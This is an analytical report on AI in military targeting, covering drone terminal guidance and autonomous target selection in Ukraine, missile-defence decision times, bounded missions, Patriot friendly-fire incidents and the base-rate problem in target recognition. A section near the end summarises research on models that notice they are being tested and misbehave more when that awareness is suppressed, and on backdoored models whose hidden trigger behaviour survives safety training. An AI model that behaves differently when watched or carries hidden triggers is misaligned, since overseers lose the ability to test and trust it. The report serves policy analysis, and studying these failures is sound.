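According to Bondar's best-known figure, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. She describes this as three to four times as many hits, which is right for pilots who start at about 20%. For those who start at 10%, it would be seven or eight times as many. Units that once used eight or nine drones on a target often need only one or two.

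Sources differ widely on how often pilots hit their targets without AI. Elsewhere in the same study, Bondar reports that highly skilled pilots hit 30–50% of the time without help. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, uses that range as his baseline and gives about 80% with AI, roughly double. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* cites data showing that even inexperienced operators become up to four times as effective. These figures are consistent if software mostly makes up for a lack of skill. Novices would then gain far more than experts, which matters to an army that keeps losing its experts.

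None of these numbers comes from a controlled trial. Bondar's are estimates that several interviewees agreed on, and some of her interviewees make drone software. A "hit" means landing within a reasonable distance of a tank or trench, which may damage the target without destroying it. Units may also save their AI drones for important targets or good weather, which could make the figures too high or too low. But the gain would still be substantial even if the figures were considerably exaggerated. An improvement from only 30% to 50%, for example, would reduce the drones needed per hit from more than three to two.

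The newer figures mostly measure how many such drones armies use. In 2024 Ukraine built nearly two million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones, or about one for every 200 built. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale spread of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range FPVs and to 2026 for the fixed-wing drones that hit supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan) cites a defence source who said Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets, one of these fixed-wing models, in the three months to September 2026, mostly with AI guidance and targeting. Eric Schmidt, who co-led the 2021 commission that warned against adopting AI too slowly, founded the company that makes the Hornet.

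Russia has also added terminal guidance to the Molniya, a foam-and-plywood drone that originally cost about $300. Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (CSIS, 2026) reports that the operator locks on to a target, and simple software then follows the high-contrast moving object in the picture without recognising what it is. Every mass-produced version now has this feature. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, against about 400 of the much more sophisticated Lancet, which costs around $50,000. Two armies under great pressure keep paying for terminal guidance, which is probably better evidence of its value than any single hit rate.

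### How often the machine picks the target

In nearly all the attacks behind those hit rates, a person had chosen the target. Ukraine told Reuters that a human must make any decision to strike, and Bondar found in 2025 that people still made the engagement decisions. So there is strong evidence that AI control helps in combat when used for terminal guidance, but very little evidence about whether it helps to let a weapon choose its own targets.

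The boundary is less clear in practice. Mex said that his guidance software has learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and that if he places his marker roughly while still two or three kilometres from a car, the software moves it onto the car. This is harmless when there is only one car on the road, but with two, the software might be choosing which one to hit. The Hornet is even harder to classify. Its reference entry lists autonomous detection, tracking and engagement of targets, but "AI guidance and targeting" could describe a drone whose operator confirms every truck or one that nobody is watching. A Russian security source quoted by the state news agency Tass said that most Ukrainian drones striking Russia fly pre-programmed routes, while operators still control some of those aimed at high-value targets.

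The clearest case of a machine choosing its own target is the V2U, a Russian drone. Ukrainian specialists who took apart examples from June and July 2025 found mobile-phone modems, so an operator may have had some control. Examples from October and November had no modem or other external link, so there was nothing to jam and nobody could approve the target. They had a small Nvidia computer running YOLOv5, a freely available program that recognises objects in images.

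Bondar also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us detected a concentration of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled, and then attacked together. She thinks the drones selected the target as a group. They may well have, but V2Us still had modems then, so an operator could conceivably have redirected them.

The evidence is better for an attack on 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a small winged drone was flying towards a petrol station when it crashed into a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove Russia let AI choose the final target. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the investigators found the recognition software unencrypted and still readable. Ruberry (2026),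 in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, cites experts who believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. But Bondar had already linked the V2U to civilian casualties in April, so these deaths may not have been the first.

Russia continues to attack with drones that use autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that such drones struck Kyiv on 2 December, and that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator. Neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army publishes how often a machine picks the target.

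In June, Bondar and a colleague wrote in *Defining Autonomy*, the CSIS paper that proposes extending the weapons rules to software, that no one had fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy". Bondar had described the V2U as fully autonomous two months earlier, but the paper sets a higher bar: a drone that is given a goal and works out the route, the target and the way to strike on its own. The V2U would count as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition even if it only selected the target.

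Bondar gives no hit rate for the V2U, and a drone flying into a wall near a petrol station is poor evidence of military value. Nobody has published a fair test, which would send the same type of drone against the same types of target, have a pilot mark the target in half of the attacks, and count what each group destroyed.

Requiring a human to choose the target probably still has two drawbacks. The operator can only choose a target that comes into view while the link works, so vehicles beyond radio range or deep inside a jammed area are safe from the drone. Strikes also require crews, who are themselves targets. Bondar and her colleague count three to six people for a typical FPV strike, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes a Ukrainian brigade that reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week to Rubicon, an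 elite Russian drone unit. Operators are exposed mostly because they have to fly the drone from near the front. An operator who only had to mark the target could sit much farther away if the link reached that far, and Ukraine's near-term aim is to let operators work from anywhere in the country.

### Missile defence and air combat

The Phalanx, a ship's gun, can use radar to pick its own targets. It calculates from an object's speed and course whether the object threatens the ship. If so, it opens fire, tracks its bullets and corrects its aim. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship, CNN reported at the time. A typical cruise missile covers a mile in about six seconds.

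Ukraine has extended the idea to cheap interceptors. *Human vs. Machine* describes the Octopus, a drone designed to find and destroy Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The article argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could cause more deaths than letting the interceptors fire under preset rules. It gives no figures, but the reasoning is sound as long as the interceptors rarely mistake something else for a drone.

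Air combat between piloted aircraft looks like the next place where speed should let a machine beat a human, and American tests partly support that. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had AI programs from eight teams fight simulated F-16 dogfights. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot five to nil. The simulation helped the program a good deal, because it had its opponent's exact position at every moment and took head-on gun shots that safety rules forbid in training.

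DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. AI programs first flew it in December 2022. Over 21 flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code, and in September 2023 the X-62A fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA did not publish who won. The X-62A started in defensive positions and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over during the dogfights.

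The results show that AI can manoeuvre a fighter safely at close quarters under training rules, but not that it beats good pilots in a real aircraft. They also could not show that human approval loses fights, because each test had one opponent and everyone knew which aircraft it was. A pilot could authorise an attack on that opponent once and leave the flying to the software. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab tested a similar arrangement. An AI agent from the company Helsing flew a Gripen E fighter through simulated long-range combat, including one flight against a real Gripen, and signalled to the pilot when to fire.

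### When approval is too slow

An article in The Cipher Brief argues for machine speed only in a specific class of decisions, and some arithmetic shows which decisions belong in that class.

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 25 km away, flying at 700 metres a second. The missile will arrive in about 36 seconds. Suppose also that the radar needs 6 seconds to establish a track and that an interceptor needs 8 seconds to launch and fly out 5 km. The crew want to hit the missile at least that far away because the debris of a fast missile keeps moving towards the ship, and the missile would cross those last 5 km in 7 seconds. That leaves the crew about 15 seconds to decide.

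Fifteen seconds is tight for one missile but possible. If ten arrive together and one operator considers them in turn, each gets about a second and a half, and reading the prompt and pressing a button would use up much of that. In general:

**time per decision = ((detection distance − safe distance) ÷ speed − tracking time − interceptor time) ÷ number of missiles**

The time an operator has for each decision depends heavily on how fast the incoming weapons are, how many there are and how far away they are detected. If an aircraft's radar detects the same ten missiles at 100 km, the operator has about 12 seconds for each. Ten propeller-driven drones flying at 50 metres a second and detected at 25 km would leave about 39 seconds each, which is enough time to look at a picture. A hundred of them would leave less than four seconds each. So the claim that defence happens too fast for people holds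 for fast missiles and very large raids, but not for a handful of slow drones.

Dividing by ten is also correct only if a person must approve each missile separately. There isn't time for that in this case, but a person could still make one decision about the whole raid. An officer who sees ten fast objects closing on the ship could use the 15 seconds to approve firing at all of them, or could have switched the system to automatic an hour earlier, when intelligence warned of an attack.

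At the other extreme, human review adds little delay to a planned strike on a building. If the staff spend six hours planning it and a commander and a lawyer take 20 minutes to review the plan, the review adds less than 6% to the time. The building won't move in those 20 minutes, so the delay could lose the target only if the strike is meant for people or equipment that might leave.

Ukraine's long-range attacks on Russian oil refineries show how slow an important strike can be. The Lyutyi drone has reportedly carried out up to 80% of the successful attacks. One of its operators told Bondar that he receives a 15-to-20-page plan setting out the mission minute by minute. Such routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. One target was over 1,250 km away, a flight of more than six hours at 200 km/h. Bondar found that even then, operators mostly steered the final approach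 by hand.

Many attacks fall between these extremes, because the target will move at some point but nobody knows when. Requiring approval then means missing the share of targets that leave while someone is deciding. In the earlier example, a brigade needed nine minutes to strike a howitzer, plus one minute for an officer to approve the strike. If enemy guns move off after anything from 5 to 25 minutes, with every time equally likely, the brigade catches 80% of them without the officer and 75% with the officer. That loss is small compared with the losses jamming causes among drones without terminal guidance. Whether approval is worth it depends on how often the officer prevents a mistake.

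### The bounded mission

In *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Eric Wesley and Aaron Poynton argue that for attacks where approval would come too late, people should make the important judgments before launch. Wesley is a retired lieutenant general who was deputy commander of Army Futures Command, and Poynton runs a defence technology company. In their example, a commander authorises an autonomous system to attack enemy armoured vehicles in a defined area for one hour. The commander sets the boundaries, the rules of engagement, the features a target must have, how confident the software must be before it fires, and the conditions under which it must stop. The system records all its actions so that investigators can reconstruct them later.

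Wesley and Poynton compare this with an operator who has been awake for 18 hours and gets a few seconds to confirm what the software has already decided. They write that this click may become "a ritual". They have a point, since a commander with a map, a legal adviser and an afternoon to decide can make a better decision than someone answering a prompt under fire. Wesley and Poynton would also vary the standard with the risk. Weapons that operate in populated areas or select people as targets would face the strongest requirements for direct human review, while those that attack clearly defined equipment in a limited area could have more freedom.

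In September 2026, Amir reported on a Swedish drone that chose what to bomb but relied on a map that a person had drawn (*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*).

But the commander's information becomes less reliable after launch. Suppose the area was empty of civilians when the mission began, and cars drive into it at random, on average one every two hours. The chance that at least one arrives during a one-hour mission is 39%. It would be 8% for a ten-minute mission, and 63% for an hour in an area with twice the traffic. Limits on the search time and area therefore provide much of the protection for civilians, and a commander who loosens them reduces that protection.

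If a car does arrive, the outcome depends on the stop conditions. A confidence threshold applies only to the identification of the tank, so the weapon could identify the tank correctly and still kill a family driving past. To prevent that, it needs a further rule, such as breaking off if it detects anything that might be a civilian vehicle within 100 metres. The software must then recognise far more than tanks. The rule would also cancel some good attacks, and an enemy could exploit it by parking tanks beside civilian cars. A bounded mission that protects civilians well therefore gives up part of the advantage that led the army to stop requiring human approval.

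Wesley and Poynton also want commanders to remain able to supervise and stop the operation. That would solve the problem of the car if someone is watching and the link works. But if the link can carry video, an operator can usually approve the target too, and if jamming has cut the link, nobody can stop the operation. There are two partial exceptions. A stop signal contains much less data than video, so it might get through when video can't. One person might also be able to watch 20 drones and stop the one that is going wrong, even if approving every attack by all 20 would be too much.

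The boundary can fail because jammers block satellite navigation as well as radio links, so a drone may be unable to determine its exact position. Drones can work out their position by comparing camera images with stored terrain images, though this is harder in fog or over featureless ground. If the V2Us of May 2025 did leave their route by themselves, they are an example of a second kind of failure, in which software that can choose targets is also free to fly toward them. An independent system that forces the drone to turn back or crash at the boundary would be a sensible precaution, but it would be only as reliable as the drone's navigation.

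The choice of target matters just as much. Wesley and Poynton chose armoured vehicles, which civilians do not drive. The mid-range drones that Axe describes attack supply convoys, and the photograph with his article shows a Hornet about to hit a van. "Enemy vans on this road between two and three o'clock" is also a bounded mission, but the software must still do the hard part of telling military vans from civilian ones. Bounded missions suit a stretch of sea, a minefield or an evacuated strip of front line. The case for them is much weaker on the supply roads where speed and range have lately made AI drones so useful.

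### When reaction time is not what limits a campaign

All of this concerns single attacks, and a side can win most of those and still make little progress. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Goldfarb and the political scientist Lindsay give a reason to expect this. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape under a tree is a howitzer. Judgment means deciding what matters, such as whether destroying the howitzer is worth the risk to the farmhouse beside it. Machine learning has made prediction much easier. They argue that this makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, because predictions are useless without them.

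Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armies that adopt AI to become more complicated, with more people managing data and deciding what goals the machines should pursue. They expect enemies to respond by attacking the data and confusing human judgment. They therefore predict uncertain, drawn-out conflicts with a lot of organisational friction, and doubt that AI will bring rapid robotic wars.

Their framework also suggests that machines can decide alone where the data are good and the goal is clear. Defending a ship in open water against fast missiles fits this description fairly well, since little else flies like that. Where the data are good but people disagree about the goal, machines should assist people. Where the goal is clear but the data are poor, as in hunting vans behind the front, automation is premature.

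The war in Ukraine supports much of this. The refinery strikes depend on analysts who know where the air defences are, and a faster decision would not have produced the 20-page plan. Supply can be an even firmer limit. Suppose a brigade finds 40 targets a day but has only 20 drones. With a hit rate of 15%, it destroys three targets. Terminal guidance that raises the rate to 75% lets it destroy 15. Removing the approval step would only let it use up the same 20 drones sooner.

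The argument has limits. AI also improves intelligence and planning, so it can loosen the constraints that Goldfarb and Lindsay emphasise, and it has improved enormously since they wrote. Some brigades are short of crews rather than drones. Autonomy saves them crew time, but nearly all of the saving comes from automating the flying and very little from automating target marking, which takes a person only a few seconds. Reaction time can also decide a campaign in a single engagement. A navy could lose an aircraft carrier because an operator was still working through a list of incoming missiles, and excellent logistics would not make up for that loss.

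### What approval costs, task by task

The table sorts the main tasks by what an army loses if a person must approve each attack.

| Task | What limits the person | Cost of approving each attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping ten fast missiles aimed at a ship | About 15 seconds for all ten | Much |
| Stopping a hundred slow drones | A few seconds for each | Much, unless many operators share the work |
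| Searching for vehicles beyond radio range or deep inside jamming | No link when the target appears | Much, since the drone cannot attack at all |
| Stopping a few slow drones | Half a minute or more for each | Little |
| Shelling a gun that will soon move | Minutes, of uncertain number | Little, and more as the other steps get faster |
| Fighting one known enemy aircraft | Seconds for manoeuvres, longer for the choice of opponent | Probably little, if one approval covers the fight |
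| Hitting a vehicle with terminal guidance | The pilot must see it before the link fails | Almost nothing once the pilot has seen it |
| Striking a refinery or another fixed building | Hours or days | Nothing |

The three tasks that the need for human approval greatly hinders carry very different risks. A ship's crew can switch on an automatic defence for a few minutes in a patch of sky they are watching. No one is watching when a drone searches a road beyond radio range, and anyone could be on that road. Refusing to automate that search would let some supply trucks through, and the number of mistakes it would prevent depends on how well the software can identify what is on the road.

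## Target identification, reliability and friendly fire

A weapon that mistakes a friendly truck for an enemy one kills soldiers on its own side, uses up a munition and leaves the enemy truck on the road. This is the simplest military argument for human oversight, and it would persuade even a commander who cared nothing for law or ethics. The argument depends on people catching a machine's mistakes. They sometimes do, but they have also approved such mistakes and made many of their own.

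### A platoon leader's mistake

In August 2009, Ray Ramos's Army Ranger platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire. His men fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight to a ricochet.

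Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, tells this story to argue that people should keep making the lethal decisions in close ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where sensors pick up little clutter, but considers a city street during a battle much harder. A child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window could be hanging laundry or about to shoot. Soldiers infer intent from behaviour and context, while software compares pixels with learned patterns and produces a probability. "AI computes; it does not judge," Ramos writes, and he doubts that more data or computing power will fix this.

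Ramos's own mistake complicates the argument, because he had air support, good radios and elite troops and still got it wrong. Leaving the decision to a human therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be right. But a machine would not necessarily have done better. All his sources agreed, and software that received only those reports would probably have produced the same answer. It would have needed other information, such as the exact positions of the other Rangers. Ramos thinks a system that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, which is a good case for decision-support software but not for an autonomous weapon.

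The story does support him on one practical point. He learned of the mistake quickly because someone called him on the radio in a panic, and an autonomous weapon that has lost its communications link cannot receive such a warning.

Ramos's broader claim, that software can never judge a street scene, is hard to test and may not matter much for friendly fire. A system that understands nothing could still make fewer mistakes than an exhausted platoon leader. Finding out whether it does requires comparing error rates, and some of the best-documented errors happened in the open sky, where Ramos expects machines to do well.

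### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system. Its radar and computer track and classify objects in the sky, and its launchers fire missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots were used to shoot down ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that they engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion.

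One was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the object an electronic request to identify itself and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

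Several faults had combined. The Patriot's computer classified objects partly by flight path. Its criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and a jet starting its descent fit them. The Tornado's encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed, most likely because of a power fault that gave its crew no warning. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider airspace. British investigators concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed.

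In the British account, the crew launched the missile, so having a human make the decision did not save the Tornado. The crew had almost no information except the Patriot's own classification, which they had been trained to trust.

Two days later, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, but nobody was hurt.

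About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (MIT Technology Review, *Preventing "Fratricide"*, 2005). A precaution that commanders had introduced after losing the Tornado contributed to the accident. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone had taken a second look. When radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Near the expected target, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, which found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18.

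*Machine Failing* counts the three incidents as 25% of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. That total includes the F-16, which the Patriot never fired at. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, or 18%, which is still a very high rate.

The Defense Science Board put much of the blame on the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system. It had performed badly in many training exercises before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries, radar planes and Navy ships also shared too little data, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Finally, the board found that largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war, in which the batteries faced nine missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft in 30 days. The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, supported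 by new software, displays and training.

Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the mismatch to the system's design. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates lower down, among aircraft, where objects are easier to confuse. Hawley calls its algorithms brittle, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. He had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and an Army investigator later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

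After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask, so Hawley thinks the order effectively removed the Patriot from combat. Luckily, Iraq had no more missiles to fire. This is strong evidence for the military argument, because misidentification led the coalition to lose two aircraft, three lives and, for the rest of the campaign, most of the use of a weapon that worked.

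It also suggests that Ramos's distinction needs a small correction. The sky over Kuwait was far less cluttered than a street, but nearly everything in it was friendly. The ratio of friendly or civilian objects to enemy ones matters at least as much as clutter.

### Eighty per cent against 98.8%

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that people make these mistakes too. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), by a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, describes how American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq in 1994 mistook two US Army Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *Machine Failing* notes that the ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display didn't show how fast altitude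 was changing, so operators had to work it out by comparing readings during combat.

A friendly-fire incident in Kuwait in 2026 may belong to either group. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, published during the investigation, reported that most observers blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot missile system, while anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet.

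The best-known comparison between people and machines comes from General John Murray, then head of Army Futures Command. According to Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* (2021), Murray recalled that the Army considered a young tank gunner ready for battle if he identified 80% of the vehicles on a set of flash cards. He said algorithms on experimental platforms could reach about 98.8%. The cards included Soviet designs such as the T-72 and Western tanks such as the Abrams and the Challenger, according to a fuller quotation in Asia Times. In Small Wars Journal, Wesley and Poynton, who favour bounded missions, use these figures to ask what is gained by treating human action itself as the safety standard.

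Murray himself drew a more cautious conclusion, stressing that the algorithm only makes a recommendation and that the soldier still decides whether to fire. He was willing to let automated defences shoot at drones and missiles without individual approval, but said that a person must take part in any decision to use lethal force against another human.

The two figures also measure different things. Eighty per cent is a pass mark, so many gunners presumably scored higher, while 98.8% is the level that some algorithms "can get to". In the published remarks, Murray does not describe the test behind the 98.8% figure, including how far away the vehicles were, whether smoke or trees hid them, and how many of the objects were not targets. A gunner in battle also has information that a flash card does not show, such as where the rest of the company is, but fear and exhaustion could easily push the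 gunner's accuracy below 80%.

### Why 98.8% accuracy can mean mostly wrong targets

Even if an algorithm kept its 98.8% accuracy in the field, most of the objects it flagged could still be the wrong ones. For example, a drone's software might examine 10,000 objects near a front line, of which 100 are enemy vehicles. If it misclassifies 1.2% of the enemy vehicles and 1.2% of everything else, it flags about 99 enemy vehicles and about 119 of the 9,900 other objects. Only 45% of the 218 flagged objects are enemy vehicles.

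The general formula is:

**share of flags that are correct = (targets × detection rate) ÷ (targets × detection rate + other objects × false-alarm rate)**

Statisticians call the proportion of targets among all the objects the base rate. With the same software, the result depends heavily on it:

| Enemy vehicles among 10,000 objects | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
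| 5,000 | 4,940 | 60 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 988 | 108 | 90% |
| 100 | 99 | 119 | 45% |
| 10 | 10 | 120 | 8% |

A test that shows the software equal numbers of tanks and other vehicles corresponds to the top row. A road behind the front, with a few military trucks in heavy civilian traffic, is closer to the bottom.

Murray's comparison still holds in one respect, because the algorithm is much better than a gunner if both can judge only by shape. A gunner who misidentified 20% of enemy vehicles and 20% of other objects would flag 80 enemy vehicles and 1,980 other objects, so only 4% of his flags would be correct. But it can still be a bad idea to let the algorithm control a weapon without human oversight.

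Wrongly flagging rocks or tractors as enemy vehicles wastes drones even when no one is hurt. In an earlier example, a brigade with 20 drones and a 75% hit rate destroyed 15 targets. If only 45% of the objects the drones attack are enemy vehicles, the same 20 drones destroy about seven enemy vehicles. Wrongly flagging the brigade's own trucks can also kill its soldiers.

A human operator can catch some of these mistakes. Suppose an operator checks all 218 flagged objects through a different sensor, rejects 90% of the non-targets and wrongly rejects 5% of the targets. That leaves about 94 enemy vehicles and 12 non-targets, so 89% of the attacks are correct. At ten seconds each, the checks take 36 minutes. Engineers could get the same 89% without the operator by making the software more cautious, but it would then miss more targets. If cutting the false alarm rate to one in a thousand meant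 missing 20 of the 100 enemy vehicles, the system would correctly identify 14 more targets with the operator than with the more cautious software alone.

Those rates are invented. The benefit depends on the operator having information that the software lacks. An operator who sees only the same blurred picture as the software will tend to misidentify the same objects, and one with automation bias may reject almost none of the software's identifications.

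The Patriot's record shows how low the false-alarm rate may need to be. It shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 flights, or roughly one in 20,000, though this measure is crude because some flights passed many batteries and others passed none. Software that wrongly flagged 1.2% of those flights would have flagged 492. The Defense Science Board similarly pointed out that with some 60 Patriot units watching so many aircraft, there were potentially millions of chances for a mistake, so even a very unlikely failure could kill someone.

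### One flaw in every copy

Soldiers mostly make mistakes independently. If each of 100 gunners has a 1.2% chance of misreading a new pattern of camouflage, about one of them will. But 100 drones running the same trained recognition software will nearly all classify that camouflage the same way if they see it from the same angle in the same light. The software might make no more mistakes than the gunners over a whole war, but many of its mistakes would happen on the same day.

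The software that misclassified the Tornado was an older, rule-based type. Any Patriot battery with the same criteria could have classified a descending jet with a broken IFF as a missile. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) warns that newer systems can carry this kind of error in their training data and learned settings. Software can also miss a real threat. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot battery's software stopped it from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers.

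People can also share errors, as Patriot crews did because the Army had trained them all to trust the system. Engineers can correct a known fault in every copy of a program much faster than an army can retrain thousands of soldiers, but finding the fault before the enemy does is difficult.

An image classifier learns from labelled examples which patterns of pixels go with each label, and these may not be the features a person would use. *Technology and Society* describes a program that recognised a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in their normal positions but made mistakes when they were in unusual ones. Computer vision has improved much since 2019, but overturned and half-burned vehicles are common on battlefields and probably still rare in training pictures.

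An enemy can cover a tank so that the software no longer recognises it, build decoys that the software mistakes for tanks, or try to corrupt the training data. Murray expects all of these tactics. In *Warfare Commander Says AI Will Dominate Future Hyperactive Battlefield* (Osborn, 2024), he argues that AI can reduce friendly fire but warns that "enemies will try to spoof algorithms".

Decoys fool people too, but an enemy that captures a weapon's software can test thousands of paint schemes on it, which it can't do with a human gunner. Ukrainian engineers, for example, could in principle test patterns on unencrypted software from a crashed Russian drone until they found some that fooled it. Encryption and frequent updates would make this harder, though updates can introduce new faults.

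Decoys also change the base rate. If the enemy adds 200 decoys to the 10,000 objects in the example, and half of the decoys fool the software, it produces 100 more wrong flags. The share of correct flags falls from 45% to 31%, even though the software recognises everything else as well as before.

### What tests of newer models have found

Recognition programs are no longer the only AI involved in choosing targets. According to *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026), American forces used large language models to help identify and prioritise targets in Iran. CNAS's working paper *Off Target* (2026) examines how these models can fail in ways that differ from recognition programs. All the experiments it reviews were done by other researchers, and none measured how well a model identifies military targets.

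The paper's main subject is misalignment, or learning the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the right. During training, heading right and seeking the coin had looked exactly the same. Targeting software could fail in a similar way if, for example, every enemy tank in its training pictures stood in an open field and the software partly learned to recognise fields. Making such a system more capable might only make it better at finding the wrong things.

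Other results concern how reliable testing is. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time in some evaluations, compared with less than 10% for the previous model. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more. In another experiment, Anthropic trained models to behave normally until they met a particular trigger. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training.

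This evidence applies only partly to weapons. A small recognition program on a drone cannot detect that it is being tested. Hidden triggers are a more general danger, since someone who corrupted a program's training data could make it ignore any vehicle with a certain mark. CNAS also acknowledges that models have so far behaved worse in experiments than in actual use, and that research into whether military settings make misbehaviour more likely is limited. Developers have since replaced the 2025 models it discusses.

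Published tests of AI in actual military tasks are scarce. Shoker and Dorsey describe a Pentagon report on new software for checking information about civilians near a target. The software reportedly cut the time for these checks by 97% in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified that figure, and it measures speed, not accuracy. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reported in March 2026 that autonomous drones from American start-ups were error-prone in Ukraine and that fairly basic jamming defeated them. They did much worse than the guidance modules that Ukrainian units praise, so results for one AI drone are a poor guide to another.

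### What a field test would have to show

A better version of Murray's comparison would have soldiers alone, software alone and soldiers assisted by software examine the same objects, at the same distances and in the same weather. Testers would record the wrong attacks, the missed targets and the time taken. If the software alone made as few wrong attacks as the assisted soldiers and found as many targets, reliability would be a weak argument for human approval. If the soldiers corrected most of the software's errors, their approval would be worth some delay.

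The objects would also need to appear in realistic proportions, with many friendly and civilian vehicles for each enemy one, including damaged vehicles, captured ones and models absent from the software's training data. Testers should report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show the false-alarm rate, which matters most to friendly troops.

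In tests, an opposing team should be free to deceive the software, and crews should not know when or where a threat will appear. The Navy's tests of Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes, fell well short of this. *Machine Failing* describes a government review, published three weeks after the airliner was shot down, which found that threats came only from a predictable area. Crews could also tell that something was about to happen when aircraft left the test area. Hawley reports that later tests of Patriot upgrades still produced incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

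Shoker and Dorsey argue that testers should examine the whole arrangement, including the data, displays, operators, command structure and pace of work. A strike on an Iranian school in February 2026, which killed an estimated 120 children, shows why. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators traced it to a missed note from an intelligence analyst and to systems that did not exchange data. Testing image recognition would not have exposed either failure.

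The number of trials needed to demonstrate a low error rate is a serious obstacle. If a system makes no mistakes in a series of independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below three divided by the number of trials. To show that it wrongly attacks fewer than one friendly object in 10,000, they would need to test it on about 30,000 friendly objects without an error. They would need about 60,000 to show that it does better than the Patriot's rough rate of one in 20,000. Filming the same truck 60,000 times would not be enough, because the trials would not be independent. Simulations can provide enough trials, but only for situations that their designers thought of.

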